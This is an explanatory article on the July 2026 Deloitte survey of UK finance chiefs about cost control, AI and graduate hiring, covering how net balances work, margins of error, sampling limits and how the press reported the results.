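# The July 2026 Deloitte survey of UK finance chiefs on AI and graduate hiring

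## The Deloitte CFO Survey and graduate hiring in the UK

In July 2026 the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte (2026) asked 58 chief financial officers of large UK companies what was affecting their graduate recruitment. They cited pressure to control costs as the main factor holding down graduate hiring for the year ahead, followed by AI and then outsourcing. Almost all of them expected UK businesses to invest more in digital technology over the next 12 months.

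A chief financial officer (CFO), or finance chief, is the executive in charge of a company's money. Some companies call the post group finance director. The CFO typically draws up the budget, works out with the chief executive and the board how to pay for the company's plans, and answers to investors and lenders for the results. Deloitte asks CFOs to rate a list of priorities that gives a fair idea of the job. Its report for the first quarter of 2024 listed eight (Deloitte, 2024): reducing costs, increasing cash flow, paying down debt, launching products or entering new markets, buying other companies, selling assets, raising capital spending, and paying more to shareholders.

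Recruitment is not on that list. Finance chiefs normally deal with graduate hiring as a budget line for salaries and training, while personnel directors and department heads decide whom to hire and what work to give them. CFOs have more say over technology than they used to. Deloitte found in *Finance Trends 2027* that finance leaders were becoming more involved in decisions about AI. The CFOs who answered the July survey were therefore well placed to know whether money for recruits was tight and whether money for software was growing, but less well placed to judge whether the software could do a trainee's work.

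### Who answers the survey

Deloitte has run the survey every quarter since 2007, and the July 2026 edition, labelled Q2 2026, was the 76th. Finance chiefs can ask to join the panel of respondents. Many questions recur, including those on confidence, uncertainty, the cost of credit and outside risks, and Deloitte can chart some of the answers back to 2008. It also adds special questions, which in early 2024 covered how geopolitical events could damage a business. In *Growing AI optimism among CFOs*, Deloitte's UK chief economist, Debapratim De, says the firm added questions for July 2026 on what drives demand for graduates. The graduate figures therefore can't be compared with a long run of earlier results, as the confidence figures can.

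Ten of the 58 CFOs who responded in July worked for FTSE 100 companies, the 100 largest listed in London, and 21 for FTSE 250 companies, the next 250 largest. The remaining 27 worked for other listed companies, large private companies and UK subsidiaries of groups listed overseas. The mix was similar in earlier editions, though the number of respondents varied.

| Edition | Dates of survey | All CFOs | FTSE 100 | FTSE 250 | Other |
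|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 12–25 March 2024 | 64 | 8 | 23 | 33 |
| Q1 2026 | 16–30 March 2026 | 79 | 12 | 29 | 38 |
| Q2 2026 | 1–13 July 2026 | 58 | 10 | 21 | 27 |

Twenty-one fewer CFOs took part in July than in March, so some of the difference between the two editions' results may come from a change in who answered. The 37 listed companies in the early 2024 sample had a combined market value of £201 billion, about 8% of the UK stock market. The survey does not cover small firms, charities or public bodies, which also recruit graduates.

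### How to read a net balance

Deloitte reports the answers on graduate hiring as net balances, which are the share of respondents giving one answer minus the share giving the opposite answer. In Deloitte's example, 37% of CFOs expected outsourcing and offshoring to reduce graduate hiring in their own business over the next 12 months and 4% expected them to increase it, so a net 33% expected a reduction.

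The note in which Deloitte explains the sum contains a slip. As printed, the rule is to subtract the share who expected a factor to increase hiring from the share who expected it to increase hiring, which would always give zero. The correct rule is:

net balance = % expecting the factor to reduce graduate hiring − % expecting it to increase graduate hiring

A high positive figure on this question is therefore bad news for graduates.

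A net balance leaves out respondents who gave neither of the two opposing answers, who made up 59% of the CFOs in the outsourcing example. A panel in which 60% expected a reduction and 27% an increase would also produce net 33%, though it would be far more divided. From the net figure alone, a reader can work out that the share expecting a reduction lies between 33%, if nobody expected an increase, and 66.5%, if nobody was neutral. A net balance also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a CFO who expects to lose one place from an intake of 200 counts as much as one who expects to close the scheme.

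Deloitte measures confidence by asking CFOs whether they are more or less optimistic about their company's financial prospects than they were three months earlier. It then subtracts the share who are less optimistic from the share who are more optimistic, according to the notes to its March edition (Deloitte, 2026). The result measures the change in optimism over a quarter, not its level. After a steep fall, a reading of zero would mean only that as many CFOs had become more optimistic as had become less optimistic since the last survey, and most of them could still be gloomier than they were before the fall.

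### How large employers recruit graduates

Graduate hiring is the recruitment of people who have recently finished a degree. Large UK companies do much of it through graduate schemes, in which each year's recruits start together and follow a set training programme, often for two or three years. Trainees commonly move between departments, and in fields such as accountancy they study for a professional qualification while they work. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE) represents larger employers that run such schemes. Claire Tyler, its head of insights, points out in *Three key trends in graduate recruitment this year* (2025) that many graduates take less structured jobs outside any scheme. Deloitte asked about "hiring of graduates" in general, which covers both kinds of job.

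In a graduate scheme, a year or more can pass between the employer's decision on numbers and the recruits' first day at work. Typically the employer sets the number of places, opens applications in early autumn, tests and interviews candidates over the winter, makes offers by spring or early summer, and takes on the new recruits the following September. Some of the competition begins earlier, since undergraduates look well before they graduate for internships and placements that might lead to a permanent job.

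On this calendar, most employers had already made their offers for September 2026 when Deloitte ran its survey in July. A CFO considering the next 12 months would mainly have been thinking of the recruiting season about to open, and most people hired in that season start work in autumn 2027. Pressure to cut costs or a new AI system can therefore change a company's plans long before fewer graduates start work. Hiring outside the schemes changes faster, because a manager can freeze a single vacancy immediately.

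Employers with graduate schemes are not short of applicants. ISE members received an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy in each of the two most recent years that Tyler covers, compared with 86 in 2022/23 and 38 in 2002/03. The rise overstates how much harder it has become to find a job, since online forms make it easy to apply to many employers and more students now meet the minimum grades. Still, with this many candidates, a fall in graduate hiring at these employers is much more likely to come from a cut in places than from a lack of applicants.

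The main alternative to hiring graduates is the apprenticeship, a paid job that combines work with training towards a recognised qualification. A degree apprenticeship leads to a full degree, so a company can hire an 18-year-old and pay for the training instead of waiting to hire a graduate. Most of the school and college leavers hired by ISE members join as apprentices. The members still hire more graduates, but they took on 1.8 for every school or college leaver in the 2024/25 season, down from 2.3 a year earlier. Graduates' share of the two groups therefore fell from about 70% to 64%. A company can shrink its graduate intake this way without hiring fewer young people. Among the employers, 40% also reported more applications from graduates for school-leaver and college-leaver roles.

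### The economy in which the CFOs answered

At the end of 2025, confidence among finance chiefs was subdued, with a net balance of -13%, though Deloitte found it better than a year earlier. Then war broke out between the United States and Iran, and energy prices jumped. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, had averaged $66 a barrel in the weeks before the Bank of England's February report. Between late April and mid-June it averaged $100, according to the minutes in the Bank's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). By June, the interest rate on bonds issued by financially sound UK companies was about half a percentage point higher than before the conflict, and markets no longer expected cuts in official rates.

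In Deloitte's March survey, CFO confidence fell to net -57%, a six-year low. CFOs rated the risk from geopolitics at 79 out of 100, up from 65 a quarter earlier, and the risk from energy prices and supplies at 70, up from 47. Cost control was a strong priority for the next 12 months for 68% of them, compared with 51% in the previous survey. A net 79% expected UK companies to hire fewer people. This forecast covered all employees, and Deloitte had not yet asked how AI might affect graduate hiring.

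By July the panel's mood had partly recovered. Deloitte reported better confidence and more appetite for risk, though its press release contains no net confidence figure to compare with the -57%. The rating for geopolitical risk had fallen to 68 and the rating for energy to 60. Of the CFOs, 47% described the level of external uncertainty as high or very high. Cost reduction and cash control remained their top two priorities, De wrote, with somewhat less emphasis on costs than before. The crisis only partly explains that ranking, because CFOs also put cutting costs and building up cash first in early 2024, when optimism was well above its long-run average. Cost control is a nearly constant concern for this panel, so its lead over AI in their answers about graduates is not surprising.

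The calm in the Middle East ended before the survey closed. Brent had fallen to about $79 in mid-June on the announcement of a peace plan, and US crude dropped as low as $68.58 in early July. On 8 July, a week after the survey opened, Bikales, Anchondo and Soraghan (2026), in *‘It’s over’*, reported that the ceasefire had collapsed and that fuel prices were rising again after falling for a month. Parks (2026), in *Oil prices jump after latest US strikes and Iran's attacks*, recorded US crude back at around $80 by 14 July, the day after the survey closed. CFOs who replied in the first days of July therefore did so at a more hopeful time than those who replied near the end.

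The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published at the end of July, estimated that the UK economy's underlying growth was only 0.1% in the second quarter, less than half of what its capacity would have allowed. Inflation was 2.6% in June and the official interest rate was 3.75%. Businesses told the Bank's regional agents that the conflict had made them more cautious about employment and had delayed some hiring. Employer National Insurance, the payroll tax on each employee's earnings above a threshold, had also gone up. Unemployment was 4.9%, and the Bank expected it to edge higher, partly because companies were cutting jobs but mainly because they were hiring little, which most affects people who do not yet have a job.

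Official figures for the quarter to June fit this picture. The employers' group CBI (2026) reported in its August labour market update that unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 was 16.2%. The number of unemployed people in this age group had risen by 97,000 in a year, compared with 88,000 across all ages, so young people accounted for more than the whole increase. However, the age group includes many people who never went to university, and the CBI advises caution because of continuing problems with the official survey behind the figures.

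Deloitte published its results on 20 July, according to Reuters' *UK chief financial officers turn more hopeful about AI* (2026). On the same day, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister and replaced Rachel Reeves with John Healey as chancellor of the exchequer, the minister in charge of tax and spending. British media called Healey's appointment unexpected, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Deloitte's press release includes a comment from the firm's UK chief executive on the new prime minister and cabinet, but the CFOs had finished answering the survey a week before either took office.

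## What finance chiefs said in July 2026

News stories soon combined the CFOs' answers on graduates, AI and digital investment, although Deloitte's questions covered different things. The graduate question was about the respondent's own company, while the digital investment question was about UK businesses in general. Some answers described a change over the past year, and others were forecasts for the next one or five years. The table compares Deloitte's July results with earlier answers to the same questions, some of them from *UK CFOs upbeat on tech investment and potential for AI*, Deloitte's release on a survey of 55 CFOs in December 2025.

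| What CFOs reported or expected | Whose business | July 2026 | Earlier readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost control reduced graduate hiring, past 12 months | Own | net 62% | – |
| Cost control will reduce graduate hiring, next 12 months | Own | net 64% | – |
| AI will reduce graduate hiring, next 12 months | Own | net 47% | – |
| Outsourcing and offshoring will reduce graduate hiring, next 12 months | Own | net 33% | – |
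| More optimistic than a year earlier that AI will improve performance | Own | 73% | 59% (Q4 2025), 39% (Q3 2024) |
| More investment in digital technology and assets, next 12 months | UK businesses | 93% | – |
| More investment in digital technology and assets, next five years | UK businesses | 96% | 96% (Q4 2025) |
| Better productivity and business performance, next five years | Not stated | 78% | 77% (Q4 2025) |
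| Productivity gains, next 12 months | Not stated | 50% | – |

### Graduate hiring

CFOs ranked what Deloitte calls a "wider business impetus for cost control" as the top factor reducing graduate hiring, at net 62% for the past year and net 64% for the next. The difference is about one respondent on a panel of 58, so they expected the pressure to continue more than to grow. The word "wider" suggests savings across the whole company, including a smaller graduate intake. A finance chief could give this answer because of employer National Insurance, energy bills or interest on the company's debt. Deloitte names only cost control, AI and outsourcing in its press release, so it is unclear whether CFOs could also have chosen weak sales or a switch to apprentices.

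AI came second for the year ahead, with a net 47% of CFOs expecting it to reduce graduate hiring in their business. The share who expected a reduction could be anywhere from 47% to 73.5%, depending on how many expected an increase. For cost control the range is 64% to 82%, and the true share is probably near the bottom, since hardly anyone would expect cost cutting to create graduate jobs. AI can plausibly work in both directions, because a company may hire graduates to build or use AI systems. The share of CFOs who expected AI to reduce their graduate hiring may therefore be well above 47%, and the gap between AI and cost control may be smaller than the 17-point difference in their net balances.

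The CFOs could name both cost control and AI as factors. If the same people answered on each factor, at least 11% expected both to reduce graduate hiring, because 64% and 47% add up to 111%. The two are also hard to separate in practice. The technology news site The Next Web reported in its account of the survey, *UK finance chiefs are warming to AI* (2026), that finance leaders have consistently preferred AI applications that cut costs to those aimed at customers. A CFO who bought software to save on salaries could reasonably report the effect under AI, cost control or both.

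The press release gives a figure for cost control over the past year, net 62%, but none for AI. De writes that cost control was the bigger hindrance in that period too, so AI's figure must be below net 62%. That range is too wide to tell whether CFOs expected AI to hinder graduate hiring more in the coming year than it had in the past one. They foresaw a sharp change if AI's past-year figure was 30%, but no change if it was 50%.

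Deloitte also says the factors it asked about "mostly had a negative impact on graduate hiring". "Mostly" implies that at least one did not, but the press release does not identify it. Readers also cannot add up the factors to forecast graduate jobs. Suppose a growing company hired 40 graduates last year, considered hiring 60 this year and settled on 50 to save money. Its CFO could truthfully answer that cost control had reduced graduate hiring, even though the intake had grown by a quarter. Neither the press release nor De's article gives the number of graduates the 58 companies had hired or planned to hire.

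### Optimism about AI

In the body of its press release, Deloitte reports that 73% of CFOs had become more optimistic over the previous 12 months about AI improving their own company's performance. The summary at the top instead says that 73% "are optimistic that AI will materially improve business performance". The figure measures the share whose optimism had increased, because in its December release Deloitte describes the 59% in the same series as finance chiefs who "have become more optimistic over the past 12 months".

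The 73% are finance chiefs who had become more optimistic about AI since July 2025, so the share who were optimistic in July 2026 could have been higher or lower. The figure leaves out those who already believed in AI and believed in it just as much a year later, but includes anyone who went from thinking it useless to thinking it might save a little time on invoices, even if they were still sceptics by most standards.

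Deloitte calls the July reading the highest since it began asking the question in 2024, but there are only three readings, and it did not ask the question between the third quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025. The last two readings also cover overlapping periods. In December the CFOs were looking back to December 2024, and in July to July 2025, so a finance chief who became more optimistic about AI in the autumn of 2025 could count in both. The 73% is a simple share of respondents, unlike the confidence figure, and Deloitte does not say how many of the other 27% had become less optimistic and how many had not changed their view. Still, majorities reported more optimism in two consecutive surveys, so the panel was very probably more optimistic about AI in mid-2026 than in 2024.

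None of this is a forecast about jobs, because AI can improve a company's performance by helping it sell more, price better or catch fraud, with as many trainees as before. The net 47% is the only published July result that connects AI with graduates.

### Digital investment and productivity

Deloitte asked CFOs about investment in "digital technology and assets", which includes cloud storage, payroll software and protection against hackers as well as AI. In March, 60% of CFOs, up from 44% a year earlier, cited more cyber-attacks as a concern when Deloitte asked how geopolitical trouble might affect their businesses over three years. Some of the digital investment that CFOs foresaw in July may therefore have had little to do with AI.

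They were also forecasting what UK businesses in general would do. A CFO can expect British companies to spend more on technology while holding her own budget flat. The law firm CMS restates the 93% as CFOs who "expect to increase investment in digital technology", which presents a forecast about UK businesses as the respondents' plans for their own companies. The 93% also doesn't measure how large a rise they expected.

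Of the CFOs on the panel, 93% expected digital investment in British business to rise, so that expectation can't explain why some companies cut graduate places and others don't. At most 73.5% expected AI to reduce graduate hiring at their own company. At least 19.5% must therefore have expected digital investment to rise without expecting AI to reduce their own graduate hiring. If no CFO thought that AI would increase graduate hiring, the minimum is 46%.

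In December, too, 96% of finance chiefs had expected digital investment to rise over five years. A figure that close to 100% can barely rise, even if enthusiasm surges. For the 12-month forecast, Consultancy.uk's *CFOs more optimistic about AI’s impact on business performance* (2026) gives 91%, while Deloitte's release gives 93%, a difference of about one respondent.

The share of CFOs who expected productivity gains over five years barely changed, from 77% in December to 78% in July. De's article gives the July share as "nearly three-quarters", slightly below the figure in the press release. The 50% who expected gains within a year are more relevant to graduates, because CFOs assessed AI's effect on hiring over the same period. Deloitte introduces this figure by remarking that many companies are well into their AI programmes, which could lead readers to credit AI with the gains. However,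 Deloitte does not say in the release that the CFOs themselves gave AI as the reason.

### From December to July

In the spring before the July survey, the panel expected UK companies to cut back widely. In March a net 46% of CFOs thought companies would reduce capital spending, which goes on lasting assets such as buildings, machinery and large computer systems. A net 72% expected a fall in discretionary spending, which companies can put off, such as travel. A net 79% expected less hiring, up from 55% at the end of 2025 and the highest figure since the second quarter of 2020, according to Bruce (2026), who covered the survey for Reuters.

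A company can cut capital spending and still invest more in digital technology, for example by postponing a new warehouse. Companies also rent much of their software by subscription and treat the fees as running costs, so this spending may not count as capital spending. The timing also differed. In December, 17% of CFOs had rated capital spending a strong priority, the highest share in two and a half years. The war began between that survey and the one in March, and by July CFOs' mood had improved again.

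The hiring figure jumped 24 points in a single quarter. Ian Stewart, then Deloitte's UK chief economist, blamed the conflict in the Middle East for the collapse in confidence and said that CFOs had rarely been more focused on costs in the past 16 years. The forecast was not specific to graduates, but it matters to the dispute about AI and graduates because it suggests that an economic shock alone can make this panel much gloomier about recruitment. Such forecasts can also shift before the job market does. Bruce notes that the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, the trade body for recruiters, found a weak but stable job market in the same month.

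Consultancy.uk reports that the share of CFOs who rated cost reduction a strong priority fell from 68% in March to 53% in July, close to its December level. The share who gave cash the same rating rose from 36% in December to 43% in March and 46% in July. Growth plans also became more common priorities between March and July, with new products and markets up 12 points to 37% and acquisitions up 5 points to 22%.

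Although CFOs' emphasis on costs had softened, a net 64% thought that cost control would reduce graduate hiring over the next year. Only 53% rated cost reduction a strong priority, so at least one CFO in ten expected cost control to hold down their graduate intake without rating it that highly. Large companies may cut graduate places to save money in ordinary times as well as in a crisis, perhaps because leaving a place unfilled is easier than dismissing someone.

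Conditions in July were better than in the spring, but 47% of CFOs still saw high or very high uncertainty, up from 38% in December. They rated the risk from weak UK productivity and competitiveness at 63 out of 100, up from 62 in March and, according to De, the highest since Deloitte first asked in 2014. CFOs had this worry before the war, and a ceasefire would not remove it.

### How the press told the story

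In a short report on 20 July, Reuters first wrote, correctly, that finance bosses were "more optimistic" about AI. It then followed Deloitte's summary in writing that 73% "were optimistic", and compared this with 59% and 39% as though all three figures measured the level of optimism. Reuters did not mention graduates or digital investment, so its readers had no reason to connect the two.

IBTimes UK's *UK CFOs Plan AI Spending Spree as Graduate Hiring Slows* (2026) made the connection its main theme a day later. The full headline also mentions the leading factor, adding "Amid Cost Cuts". But the article's online summary describes CFOs as "prioritising AI investment over hiring new graduates", and a picture caption refers to a "shift toward software over staff" that is already affecting graduate recruitment. Reading Deloitte's results as a spending spree requires assuming that digital technology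 means AI, that a forecast for UK businesses describes the CFOs' own plans, and that the increase will be large. Reading them as a preference for AI over graduates also requires treating answers to two separate questions as a single choice.

The Next Web drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same survey, that CFOs were warming to AI while keeping their spending in check. It, too, treated the 73% as a level of optimism, and wrote that sentiment towards AI had doubled in two years. In fact, the share of CFOs who said they had become more optimistic over the preceding year had almost doubled. The article cited the 96% and 77% from an earlier edition as evidence that CFOs were holding back, and added that few expected much gain within 12 months. It left out the July findings that half of the panel expected productivity gains within that time and that 93% expected digital investment to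 rise, along with everything about graduates.

There is some basis for describing the finance chiefs as cautious about money. Cost reduction and cash were still the panel's top two priorities, and a company can be optimistic about AI without spending more on it. One outlet could report a spending spree and another tight control of spending because the published results contain no figure for what the 58 companies themselves planned to spend on AI.

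Other coverage made smaller changes to the wording. Scottish Financial News' *CFO confidence in AI grows as firms plan digital investment* (2026) presents the 93% under the heading of "investment intentions" and reports that 78% of CFOs expected AI to deliver better productivity. It also describes the net 64% as those who expected cost control to remain the main constraint on graduate recruitment. CFOs had said only that cost control would reduce recruitment, and it ranks as the main constraint when its score is compared with those of the other factors. Consultancy.uk writes that three-quarters of CFOs expected AI to shield them from the effects of geopolitical trouble, a view that is not in Deloitte's press release.

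Deloitte's statement that cost control was the biggest dampener on graduate hiring is consistent with the survey answers. A headline saying that many finance chiefs expected AI to reduce graduate hiring at their companies would be too, since at least 47% did. The answers don't show that finance chiefs preferred AI to graduates, because a CFO who had protected the AI budget while cutting trainee places could have given the same answers as one who had cut both. Testing that claim would require evidence of how each company's AI budget and graduate intake were changing, and whether savings on one were funding the other. Deloitte asked more directly about AI and jobs in its autumn survey. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reports that 52% of CFOs in that survey expected the technology to cut headcount, but the question covered employees of every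 age.

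## What 58 answers can and cannot show

Suppose Deloitte had picked its 58 CFOs at random from all the large companies in the UK. Their answers would still differ somewhat from those of the whole group, because another draw would have produced other people. Statisticians call this sampling error and usually express it as a 95% margin: in about 95 of 100 such draws, the sample's figure would land within that distance of the true one. For a simple share p among n respondents,

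95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Of the 58 respondents, 73% had become more optimistic about AI. The formula gives a margin of about 11 points either way, which would point to a true share between 62% and 84%. The formula is unreliable for shares near 100%, so the Wilson interval is a better method for the 93% who expected more digital investment. It gives a range of 84% to 97%.

### Margins for the graduate figures

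A net balance needs a different formula. Give each CFO a score of 1 for expecting a factor to reduce graduate hiring, −1 for expecting it to increase hiring, and 0 otherwise. If a and b are the shares expecting a reduction and an increase, the average score is a − b, which is the net balance. The average of the squared scores is a + b. The variance of the net balance is therefore

variance = (a + b − (a − b)²)/n

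The Richmond Fed's *Why Use a Diffusion Index?* (2022) gives the same formula for its monthly business surveys ("diffusion index" is the American term for a net balance). For outsourcing, a is 0.37 and b is 0.04, so the variance is 0.0052 and its square root is 0.072. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the range around net 33% is 19% to 47%.

For cost control and AI, Deloitte published only the difference between a and b, so the margins for these two depend on how many CFOs gave the opposite answer. The lower figures in the table apply if no CFO expected an increase, and the higher figures apply if no CFO was neutral.

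| Expected to reduce graduate hiring, next 12 months | Net balance | 95% margin if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Cost control | 64% | 12 to 20 points |
| AI | 47% | 13 to 23 points |
| Outsourcing and offshoring | 33% | 14 points |

All three results are well away from zero even with the widest margins of error, so chance in who was sampled would not explain why more CFOs expected each factor to reduce graduate hiring than to increase it.

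Some CFOs probably skipped questions. Deloitte reported that 73% had become more optimistic about AI, but 42 of 58 is 72% and 43 of 58 is 74%. No whole number out of 58 gives the 96% who expected more digital investment over five years either, or the 37% and 4% in the outsourcing example. One or two missing answers could explain these figures, since 41 of 56 is 73% and 55 of 57 is 96%. Weighting could too, but the press release mentions none. Losing two respondents widens the margin of error on 73% by only a fraction of a point.

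Comparisons between editions have larger margins of error because both samples contribute error. The share of CFOs reporting more optimism about AI rose 14 points between December, when 55 took part, and July. For two separate random samples of those sizes, the margin of error on the change would be about 17 points. The 34-point rise since 2024 is too large for sampling error to explain, if the 2024 panel was a similar size.

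### Cost control's lead over AI

Among the CFOs who answered, cost control led AI by 17 points, but it is harder to say whether it would also have led among all large companies. If one random group of 58 had rated cost control and another had rated AI, the margin of error on the gap would be at least 18 points, slightly more than the gap.

However, the same CFOs answered both questions, so the margin of error on the gap depends on how many named both factors. CFOs who named both, or neither, add nothing to the gap. For simplicity, the following figures assume that nobody expected either factor to increase hiring. If everyone who named AI also named cost control, 17% named cost control alone, and the margin falls to about 10 points. If the overlap was as small as possible, 53% named only cost control and 36% named only AI, and the margin rises to about 24 points.

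The gap would exceed its margin of error if at least 32% of the panel had named both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 30% would have done so (0.64 × 0.47). It would therefore be enough if CFOs worried about costs were slightly more likely to count on AI as well, which they probably were. But any CFOs who expected AI to increase graduate hiring would widen the margin again. Deloitte could settle this by publishing a table of how many CFOs gave each combination of answers.

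### The companies that did not answer

All these margins are calculated with formulas for random samples, but the respondents were volunteers. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, lets a survey of volunteers report a margin only if it explains the statistical model behind it and how the researchers checked the model's assumptions. Deloitte's press release reports no margin. It also doesn't include the exact question wording or the statement on weighting that AAPOR asks for.

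About a tenth of the FTSE 100 and a twelfth of the FTSE 250 took part, so 319 of those 350 companies did not. Suppose the CFOs of 23 of the 31 participating companies (74%) had become more optimistic about AI. Without any assumption about the other 319, the share of all 350 CFOs who had become more optimistic could be anywhere from 7% to 98%. A narrower estimate assumes that the companies that stayed out resemble those that took part, and they may not. A CFO who is enthusiastic about AI might be more willing to answer questions about it, while one who is busy closing a factory might not have time.

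More respondents would not fix this problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that election polls report a "total margin of error" that covers all sources of error, including sampling. It is based on the mean squared error, which is the sampling variance plus the square of any bias. Suppose CFOs who answer Deloitte are 10 points more likely than the rest to have become more positive about AI. The standard error on the 73%, before multiplying by 1.96, is 5.8 points, so the typical total error is √(5.8² + 10²), or 11.6 points. With 5,800 respondents, it would still be about 10 points.

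The panel's make-up probably affects its answers about AI and jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US finance executives near the end of 2025. Those at companies with 500 or more employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% in 2026, while those at smaller companies expected slight growth. Most of the expected losses were in finance and highly skilled services. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, also found that larger UK companies expected AI to cut employment more.

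Because Deloitte's CFOs all work for large businesses, they are likely to be gloomier about AI and jobs than UK employers as a whole. The mix of industries also affects the results, but the press release does not give it. Each CFO accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, so replacing five retail CFOs with five from banks could move a net balance by nearly 9 points, or twice that if the bank CFOs all gave the opposite answer.

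The Decision Maker Panel (2025), a monthly survey run by the Bank of England, handles these problems better. The Bank invites randomly selected businesses with at least ten employees and weights the results by employment, so that they match the official register of UK businesses. It gets about 2,500 responses a month. Companies can still refuse to take part, but the Bank knows which ones it invited.

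### Counting companies instead of jobs

A net balance doesn't account for the size of each company's intake, so it can show a fall in graduate hiring when the total is rising. In a hypothetical sample, 57 companies each hire 20 graduates a year and the 58th hires 1,500. If the 57 each cut two places and the 58th adds 150, a net 97% of companies reduce their intake, but the total number of graduates hired rises from 2,640 to 2,676.

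Net balances often track employment better than this example suggests. *Understanding Diffusion Indexes* (Pinto, 2025) splits changes in US employment growth into two parts, the number of industries adding or losing jobs and the size of those gains or losses. Until 2020, the number of industries explained much of the movement. Size mattered more in recessions and dominated in the pandemic. A count of companies is therefore a reasonable guide in calm times, but it can mislead when a few employers make very large cuts. For graduate recruitment it can mislead at any time, because some employers run far larger schemes than others.

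Bigger surveys have the same problem if they ask only about direction. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers at 1,247 firms rated how AI would affect their entry-level hiring over two years, on a scale where 3 meant no change. The average was 2.68, with a margin of error of only 0.04, but the paper warns that its measures don't show how many hires would be gained or lost.

### Cost control and AI as overlapping answers

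The need to save money and AI can both contribute to the same cut in graduate hiring. If a company must save £1 million, its managers may choose to take on fewer graduates because new software can draft the reports that trainees used to write. The company would be cutting spending to save money, but AI would be the reason it chose to cut graduate hiring.

Even a well-informed CFO could not always divide such a cut between its causes. Suppose the company would have hired 100 graduates in an ordinary year, 90 under cost pressure alone, 95 with AI alone, and 70 with both, because AI makes it easier to save money on trainees. It would then have hired 25 more graduates without cost pressure, or 20 more without AI. Those effects add up to 45 places, although the intake fell by only 30, because the 15 places lost only when both factors were present are counted twice.

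This kind of overlap is probably common among large companies. Baslandze and colleagues asked how AI was raising productivity and found that cost reduction mattered more at large firms than at small ones, though product innovation mattered at both. In Australia, Deloitte (2026) found that cost control had become a major concern for finance chiefs as AI made their departments more efficient. Fewer than 10% said AI was lifting revenue.

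Department heads usually make the hiring decisions, so a CFO may also never learn whether a department dropped two trainee posts because of a tighter budget or a new AI tool. Deloitte asked finance chiefs what they thought the cause was, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of otherwise similar companies with and without the tool.

### How well executives predict

Executives predict their own companies' total employment fairly well. Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' year-ahead forecasts of sales and employment growth with the actual results, and the two matched closely. Most of their respondents were chief executives, CFOs or other senior managers, much like Deloitte's panel. A CFO's forecast that the company will hire less therefore deserves some weight.

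Forecasts of AI's effect on employment are less tested. UK executives in the same study estimated that AI had lowered employment at their companies by about 0.14% over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect. They expected a fall of 1.4% over the next three years, up from the 0.8% they had forecast in early 2025. A small group of UK firms that expected cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which would affect new graduates more than existing staff. US employees, asked similar questions about their own workplaces, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%, so the forecast depends partly on who is asked.

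The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has come closest to checking such forecasts, by repeating its questions to businesses in and around the city. In 2024, about 13% of service firms using AI expected to lay off workers because of it within six months. A year later, only 1% said they had done so in the previous six months, according to the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). In that 2025 survey, about 13% again expected layoffs. The following year, 4% reported them, according to *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

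Hiring forecasts were closer to what happened. In August 2025, nearly a quarter of the service firms planning to use AI expected to hire fewer workers as a result. A year later, about 15% of those using it said they had. But about 13% had hired more workers because of AI, so subtracting one group from the other, as in Deloitte's net balances, would leave only about 2%. The comparison is rough because each August's forecasts covered the following six months, while its reports covered the previous six. Layoffs made in the autumn would therefore appear in neither year's report. Even so, the pattern is a reason to expect that fewer of Deloitte's CFOs will cut graduate hiring because of AI than said they would.

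Changing employers' beliefs about AI may not change their hiring plans much. An experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) shifted employers' views of how far software could automate jobs in tax and auditing. Most effects on planned hiring were too small to distinguish from zero. The exception was that employers who came to see tax clerks' work as easier to automate planned slightly less hiring.

CFOs also tend to be too sure of their predictions. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from US executives, who gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to be right. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. The executives were similarly overconfident about their own firms, and did worst when uncertainty was high. Yet in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020)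 found no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism in 14,800 CFO forecasts of returns on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The average of many CFOs' forecasts may therefore be more useful than how sure any one CFO is. Deloitte did not publish how sure its respondents were about graduate hiring.

### Reasons that sound better than others

A company with weak sales can look modern instead of badly run if it blames AI for its job cuts. Fortune (2026) reported that in January the research firm Oxford Economics said it suspected some companies of doing this to please investors. Fortune (2026) also reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has an interest in how people see AI, agreed that there was some "AI washing" but said AI was really displacing some jobs. People Managing People, a trade site, cites a Resume.org poll in which 17% of hiring managers said their companies blamed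 AI for layoffs caused by money troubles, and another 42% said they did so "somewhat". The poll is weak evidence because "somewhat" is vague.

These accounts concern layoffs that companies explain in public. Deloitte publishes only totals, so a CFO on its panel gains little by giving an answer that investors would like. If some gave such answers out of habit, AI's score would be too high and cost control's real lead would be larger than 17 points. But finance chiefs might also be more comfortable citing cost control than admitting that software was replacing young people, which would push the scores the other way.

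Some executives may also sincerely name AI as a reason for cuts before it has saved them anything. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, notes that some companies are cutting jobs even though most executives have yet to see a gain. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than their companies' revenue and employment figures implied, and think the gap reflects a delay before the benefits reach revenue. A CFO could cut next year's graduate places because they expect savings that then arrive late or never. AI would still have caused the cut, even though it wasn't doing the graduates' work.

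### Deloitte's interests and the survey's strengths

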